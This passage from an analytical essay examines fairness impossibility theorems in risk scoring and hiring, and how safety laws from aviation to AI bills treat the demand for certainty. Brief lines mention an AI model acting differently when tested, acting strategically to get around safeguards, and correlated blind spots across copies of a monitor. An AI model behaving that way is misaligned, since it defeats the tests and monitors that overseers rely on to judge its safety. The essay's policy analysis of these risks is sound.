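Chouldechova's version has a further exception. If a tool never gives a high score to someone who would not reoffend, its precision is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in every group. It can then miss half the reoffenders in each group and still equalise all three of her measures. Such a tool would fail Kleinberg and colleagues' first condition, because a low score would correspond to a different risk of reoffending in each group. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a third of the low scorers in the first group would reoffend, compared with a ninth in the second.

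Both results concern yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that when the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount a borrower repays, the criteria conflict only under extra conditions, because differences in one part of the range can cancel differences in another.

### Whether fair algorithms are impossible

Some people took these proofs to mean that no algorithm can be fair. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design". *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) quotes an academic article that concludes that "total fairness cannot be achieved".

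The news report is wrong about the cause of the conflict, which is unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. Redesigning the test would not remove it, but a tool can still meet some of the criteria. In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a court could require both error rates to be 20 percent in both groups. A high score would then be right 80 percent of the time in the first group and only 50 percent of the time in the second. Whether that is unfair depends on what the court does with the score. The conclusion that "no algorithm can be fair" follows from the theorem only with the added premise that fairness means meeting all the criteria exactly.

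The same arithmetic applies to people. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result holds "whether the risk score is determined by an algorithm" or by human decision-makers. The decisions of a judge who detains defendants who seem dangerous, or of a loan officer who turns applicants down, also have a precision and two error rates. Replacing COMPAS with unaided judges would not remove the conflict, and would make it harder to measure because judges do not usually write down a probability. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer human judgement, although there may be other reasons to prefer it.

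### Allowing small differences

Few laws demand exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can approximately meet their three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. They did not work out how much leeway this leaves in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that it leaves a lot.

Suppose the base rates in two groups are 50 and 40 percent, and the tool has a precision of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both. The false positive rates are then 20 and 13.3 percent. If the tool gives slightly more people in the second group a high score, its precision there might fall to 78 percent and its false negative rate to 18 percent, while its false positive rate rises to 15.4 percent. None of the three measures then differs between the groups by more than 5 points.

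Bell and colleagues derive a formula for how often this is possible when equal accuracy replaces equal precision. That problem is easier because a tool that misclassifies 20 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else is 80 percent accurate, whatever a group's base rate. For equal precision, they had to count solutions by computer.

They also tested the idea on five real datasets about school tests, loans, diabetes, and employment and travel in New York. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, they looked for a way of selecting people in which precision and error rates differed by at most 5 points between groups and at least 30 percent of the selections were wrong. One existed in 29 of 32 cases.

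| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Was a near-equal selection possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian school test in maths, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | Yes, for selections of 5 to 90 percent of people |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | Yes, for selections of 5 to 55 percent |
| Ukrainian school test in German, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | No |
| Ukrainian school test in Ukrainian, male and female | 11% and 4% | No |

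The last case failed with base rates only about 6 points apart, while the New York case succeeded with a difference of about 20 points. Near-equality is easier to achieve when base rates are close to one half, so the size of the difference is not a reliable guide by itself.

In the experiment, the computer chose people whose outcomes it already knew, whereas a real tool has to predict them. The 29 successes therefore show that a fair selection exists in nearly every dataset, but not that a model can be trained to find it. Bell and colleagues leave training such a model as an open problem.

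With the base rates from Broward County, it is mathematically possible for a tool to have precision of 65 percent for Black defendants and 60 percent for white ones, false negative rates of 48 and 43 percent, and false positive rates of about 30 and 25 percent. It would miss almost half the reoffenders. To approach these figures with COMPAS, a court would have to use a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones. Green warns that in many cases this would break the American legal rule against treating people differently because of their race.

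### Choosing a criterion, or changing the decision

The more modest conclusion that the choice between criteria is political is largely right. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept, without guidance from the theorem. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any of their three conditions over the others. The result resembles Arrow's theorem in this respect, as *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) notes.

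The choice between fairness criteria is political, but it can be informed by what happens to people with high scores. If a school uses a prediction tool to offer tutoring, a false negative leaves a struggling pupil without help, while a false positive wastes some of a tutor's time, so there is a good case for equalising false negative rates across groups. If a high score sends someone to jail, a false positive does far more harm.

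Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule under which low scorers get the minimum penalty and high scorers the maximum. The average difference in penalty between two groups of defendants is then the difference between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the difference in how often the groups get high scores. If a high score adds twelve months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants.

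The formula also helps explain Green's objection to the whole debate. If a high score added one month instead of twelve, the average difference would fall to about six days without any change to the algorithm. Green argues that researchers who compare fairness criteria take for granted both the decision and the conditions that produced the base rates. He recommends that courts detain fewer people or respond to high risk with support, and that governments reduce the disadvantages that lead to crime. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending.

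He also observes that a perfectly accurate tool would meet every criterion in the dispute and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because a larger share of them would reoffend. In his view, this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created. If he is right, a tool can meet all the criteria and still produce unjust results.

Green calls these reforms an escape from the impossibility. Equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions, so reducing social inequality would remove the conflict, but that could take decades. Lowering the stakes makes the conflict matter less but doesn't remove it. Neither reform helps a judge decide tomorrow's cases. His argument is most useful before a government buys a tool, when it can still ask whether the decision needs to be so harsh.

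*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the classic proofs treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour, and so the base rates, in response to how a system classifies them. A regulator who measures base rates only once, before a system goes into use, may therefore rely on outdated figures.

### Whether the law should name a metric

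Regulators can still set fairness criteria even though some of them conflict. The theorem makes it impossible to satisfy a law that requires exactly equal precision and exactly equal error rates in every case, but a law could require one of these, or accept differences up to a stated limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) goes further and argues that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. That is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of fairness, but a test can still catch bad systems. The paper also shows that approximate fairness is possible, though it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the difference in base rates.

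Green notes that machine-learning models typically satisfy Northpointe's kind of criterion by default, because they are trained to predict accurately. If neither the law nor a regulator specifies a metric, developers will mostly end up with that one, whether or not anyone thinks it suits the purpose.

A better argument against a single metric comes from European law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examined European and national court rulings and concluded that equality law, by design, provides no fixed test that a programmer could build into a system. Courts look at the circumstances of each case. As *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains, a system that passes a fairness metric may still discriminate unlawfully. A practice that disadvantages one group may also be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. For example, if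 a fire service's strength test rejected more women than men, a court would want to know whether firefighters need that much strength, which error rates cannot show. This argument does not depend on the impossibility theorem and would apply even if all groups had the same base rate.

The European Union's AI Act follows this approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", as quoted in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), neither the Act nor the 2026 regulation that amended it specifies how to measure bias. They leave the choice to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of equality law. Under the amendment, these duties will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring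 only from 2 December 2027, so there is still time for a standard to specify which metrics suit which uses.

Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, selecting people from a protected group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group is evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the rule to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). If an employer hires 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference.

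This metric can conflict with equal precision. Suppose half the applicants in one group would do the job well but only a fifth of those in another would, and a tool has a precision of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups. It will select 50 of every 100 applicants from the first group and 20 of every 100 from the second, so the ratio of selection rates is 40 percent. To raise the ratio to 80 percent while still selecting 50 from the first group, it would have to select 40 from the second, at least half of whom would do the job badly.

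The rule is workable because a low ratio is only evidence. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer with a low ratio can defend its screen on that ground or look for a better screen. It should also have to defend its figures for who "would do the job well", since these may come from managers' biased ratings.

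Federal agencies are moving away from this approach. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up cases based on disparate impact, meaning harm to a group without proof of intent. The commission argued partly that such cases effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The conflict between selection ratios and precision gives this argument some force, because a company can be tempted to fix its ratio by using a separate cut-off for each group. But it can also justify its screen or replace it, so the pressure falls well short of a requirement. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. The Supreme Court is due to hear a case on disparate-impact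 liability.

New York City requires bias audits for automated hiring tools and, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), public transparency. The city's rules use the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule but set no pass mark. Employers publish the ratio, and applicants and courts can judge it for themselves. But a good ratio is weak evidence of fairness. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study of tools that passed such audits but still discriminated by race and role. This could happen if a tool favoured white applicants for one job and Black applicants for another, so that the totals looked balanced.

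For risk scores, a regulator could go beyond selection ratios and require every developer to publish the four counts in ProPublica's table for each group, along with the definition of the outcome and the differences it considers acceptable. Those counts were enough to calculate both sides' figures. Error rates are harder to measure in hiring and lending, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed or whether refused borrowers would have repaid. Selection ratios avoid this problem because they require only the decisions. To get error rates from a bank, a regulator would have to persuade it to lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and to accept the losses.

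## What safety laws ask for: proof, reasonable assurance or acceptable risk

No company could obey a law that required its hiring tool to meet every fairness criterion exactly, but many could obey one that capped the differences between groups. Similarly, a theorem that rules out certainty conflicts with a safety law only if the law demands certainty.

Safety laws use roughly four standards. Suppose a company wants to sell software that sets the dose of an insulin pump. A law could require proof that the software never harms a patient. It could set a numerical limit, such as one dangerous dose per ten million days of use. It could require reasonable assurance, meaning enough evidence to satisfy a competent regulator that patients are adequately protected. Or it could require only that the company publish a plan for managing risk and follow it.

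Undecidability is an obstacle only to laws that demand proof, and even then an engineer may well be able to prove that a particular medical pump never delivers more than ten units an hour. That proof would not show whether ten units an hour is safe for every patient, which is a medical question. Laws that set numerical limits or ask for reasonable assurance don't require certainty, but they rely on tests, so a system that behaves differently when tested can still pass without meeting them.

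### What the statutes say

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The main American laws on advanced AI are state laws, which mostly regulate the developer's process.

| Law | Operative words or duty | Standard | Theorem that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Acceptable risk | None forbids it; indistinguishability results weaken the evidence from tests |
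| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Acceptable risk | Results on inevitable errors, but only if "appropriate" means no errors |
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Process | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Process | None |
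| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Process, with an outside check | None for an audit of conduct; undecidability if auditors had to certify every possible model |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | "reasonable assurance", later "reasonable care" | Reasonable assurance, then reasonable care | None forbids it; indistinguishability results weaken the evidence from tests |

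The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large collection of medical records would meet. The final text adds the words "to the best extent possible".

Neither of the Act's two duties in the table applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 amendment delayed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. She may be right about the cost of complying, but no theorem proves that an acceptable level of risk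 is unattainable.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would replace this rule with duties close to California's.

SB 1047 changed in a similar way. Earlier drafts required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and one draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August 2024 legislators replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard that courts already apply to drivers and doctors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used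 in risky settings, and did not argue that safety is impossible to guarantee.

Impossibility theorems therefore don't undermine the American laws that survived, partly because those laws require so little. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But it lets each developer choose the thresholds at which it will act, so a company that published lax thresholds and kept to them would comply. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a related complaint about voluntary commitments that depend on a company's own tolerance for risk. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

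### A law that accepted no risk

The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress soon extended the rule to dyes. In 1987 a federal court overturned the approval of two dyes used in cosmetics, although the government had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other.

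Officials can apply this law because it depends on whether a study has found harm, not on proof that the additive is harmless. But it also bans products whose risk is negligible. Laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces of chemicals, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result." For substances that may cause cancer, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million.

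Lawmakers could write an AI statute in the same form, for example by banning any model that testers have found able to help design a pathogen. A single successful demonstration would establish a violation, so undecidability would not prevent enforcement. However, the law would not cover a dangerous model if testers had failed to elicit that ability.

### How aircraft engineers arrive at one in a billion

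American and European aviation rules require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in official guidance as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible systems failures that could destroy it, so they allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

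A manufacturer could not verify that figure by flying the aircraft, because 95 percent confidence would require about three billion hours without the failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

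This calculation is only as reliable as the assumption that the failures are independent. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, and the odds against losing all of them were supposed to be about a billion to one. In 1989 an engine fan disk broke apart over Iowa and its fragments disabled all three. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board.

For software, aviation authorities require developers to trace each line of critical code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly. They don't apply the one-in-a-billion figure, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate. The required process can also fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose software relied on a single sensor and on the assumption that pilots would correct a fault within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

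Nuclear regulators combine the standards. Before licensing a power reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger the public. The commission also uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years would have produced about two such accidents. At least five power reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This difference shows why a regulator should compare calculated risks with experience, although it does not refute the commission's estimates for any particular American plant, because many of those five reactors predated the benchmark or were outside the commission's control.

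American law also requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers. The phrase is therefore ordinary in the regulation of dangerous products, though some of SB 1047's opponents considered it too demanding.

### What AI lacks

Engineers can't calculate a language model's failure rate from its parts, because an individual weight has no failure rate. Redundancy also helps less when monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose ten monitors each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss the same action once in 10<sup>20</sup> cases. If they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same actions, leaving the rate at one in a hundred. Monitors built by different companies would do better, but these companies train on much of the same text, so their models' errors may still be correlated.

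Unlike an aircraft's hydraulic system, a chatbot has users who search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and a capable model might itself act strategically to get around them. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months, and the new model may behave in ways that can't be predicted from the old one's record.

For common, recoverable errors, though, random checks of real use can give better evidence than aircraft makers have. A company that reviewed 10,000 requests a week could estimate the rate of wrong tax advice to within about one percentage point, so a numerical limit on such errors is feasible now. Nobody can support a comparable figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no record of accidents and no accepted list of the ways it could occur.

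Incident reports could supply part of the missing record. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, and the RAISE Act will require reports within three. Aviation became safer largely because investigators published what went wrong and regulators changed the rules. This method works for AI as long as early failures are small enough to learn from.

### The demands closest to certainty

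Proposals to ban superintelligence would require more. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

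Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* includes an exchange between Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the statement's supporters. Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" issue. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence, but he did not see how research could proceed if superintelligence had to be proven safe first. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

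The statement does not contain the word "proven", and scientists often reach consensus without a proof, as they did from decades of studies showing that smoking causes lung cancer. No theorem prevents anyone from meeting the condition if it means strong evidence about a particular design. But if it means a method guaranteed to identify every unsafe system and approve every safe one, Turing's result makes the condition impossible to meet, and the prohibition would be permanent.

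Ball's worry about research applies on either reading. Scientists would have to agree about a machine that nobody has built, using evidence from weaker systems that may behave differently. If the evidence needed to lift the prohibition could come only from building something close to superintelligence, the prohibition would block it. Supporters can answer that the statement would still allow most AI research, including work on how to control existing models. Scientists don't yet know whether that work would be enough.

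One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, has ever met both conditions. That is roughly true of inventions in their early years, since nobody needed a consensus to build the first aeroplane. But a manufacturer now has to convince a regulator before selling a new vaccine, and in democracies regulators answer to elected politicians.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, contains several restrictions that end at different points. In March, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres.

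| Restriction | When it would end | Does a theorem prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence | On scientific consensus about safety and control, and public support | Only if scientists insist on a guarantee covering every case |
| The Act's ban on superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals it | No, because no evidence would lift it |
| The Act's pause on advanced AI | When a new federal department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | No |
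| Moratorium on new data centres | When Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers | No |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The permanent ban would cover systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In his evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Yampolskiy asked for indefinite control, which is much closer to a demand for certainty.

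Undecidability is more relevant to deciding which systems the ban covers. The bill also prohibits any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research and, according to Roll Call, the capacity to deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Investigators have evidence that a model can help design such weapons if it writes a working plan for a nerve agent, but if it refuses, they can't be sure that it would refuse every other prompt.

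In a criminal trial, this uncertainty favours the developer, because the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It favours the government under the licensing system that would follow the pause. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, and an application could fail because of the same gap in the evidence.

Before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar released an outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a broader definition. It included any system that "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks. No developer could test every possible modification. A court would have to decide what "easily" means, perhaps by asking what a skilled engineer could do in a month on a stated budget.

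Reason criticises the bill for banning systems because of what they could do, not harm they have done. But governments already ban some things on that basis, such as holding weapons-grade uranium without a licence. Reason's stronger objection is that the bill would, by the sponsors' own account, outlaw systems already in use, because their press release said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. It would apply until people have better control of the situation, and no theorem shows that better control is impossible.

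### Two conclusions from the same premise

People who accept that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI still disagree about whether governments should ban it. The case for a ban also requires the value judgment that no chance of the harm is acceptable, whatever the benefits. Hunt and Yampolskiy make that judgment when they reject merely probabilistic confidence in its safety.

The premise that no chance of catastrophe is acceptable also counts against a ban if it is applied consistently. No government can guarantee that a ban will stop a secret project in another country, or that people without advanced AI will survive a pandemic that AI might have helped prevent. If every available option carries some chance of catastrophe, a rule against taking any chance gives no basis for choosing between them. Supporters of a ban would do better to argue that it would make catastrophe much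 less likely.

Others conclude that if safety cannot be guaranteed, the law should not require it. That follows only if incomplete protection is not worth its cost. Seat belts do not guarantee safety, but they cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by nearly half, and most countries require them.

The demand for completeness also appears in arguments about enforcement. In a House of Lords debate in June about a general AI law, Lord Markham said that Britain risked being "on the wrong side of history" unless every country and terrorist group signed up to the same rules (Hansard, 2026). He accepted controls on some harms, such as giving people knowledge of biological weapons. But his general point would also count against criminal laws, which some people break in every country. His stronger argument was that Britain might give up its own capabilities without reducing the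 danger from anyone else's. Baroness Harding rejected inaction but called a ban "a really bad idea" and asked for good regulation, and neither speaker cited an impossibility theorem.

The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. A licensing system makes developers wait until they can show enough evidence of safety, whereas ordinary liability law lets them go ahead and requires anyone harmed to prove the harm afterwards. Liability works reasonably well for a faulty toaster because a court can order compensation, but it doesn't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

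A calculation shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 100 units but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 units of harm. If a government approves it at once, the expected value is about 90. Suppose instead that developers could first run a test that would certainly reveal any flaw that would cause the disaster, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 5 percent. Testing first is then better, with an expected value of about 95. If people could stop the disaster early and limit the harm to 1,000 units, immediate approval would be worth almost 100 and the test would not be worth the delay.

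If a flawed system would pass the test as easily as a safe one, the delay brings no information and the expected value of waiting falls to about 85. Santos-Grueiro's result on indistinguishable systems affects the choice between testing and immediate approval because it identifies conditions under which more of the same testing is useless. It does not favour immediate approval in general. With a one in 100 chance of disaster, approval would have an expected value of about −900, and a government without a useful test should refuse. It could reconsider if researchers developed a different kind of evidence, such as a way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

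Physicists faced a milder version of this problem before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared that it would create particles or black holes that could destroy the Earth. A safety review at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, relied on evidence from cosmic rays. They had already produced collisions at least as energetic on Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme, without destroying the planet. The review did not try to prove that such a disaster was impossible under every conceivable theory of physics. The organisation that wanted to take the risk supplied the evidence, and outside physicists could check it. Superintelligence has no such natural record, so its developers would have to find another kind of evidence before a regulator could reasonably approve it.
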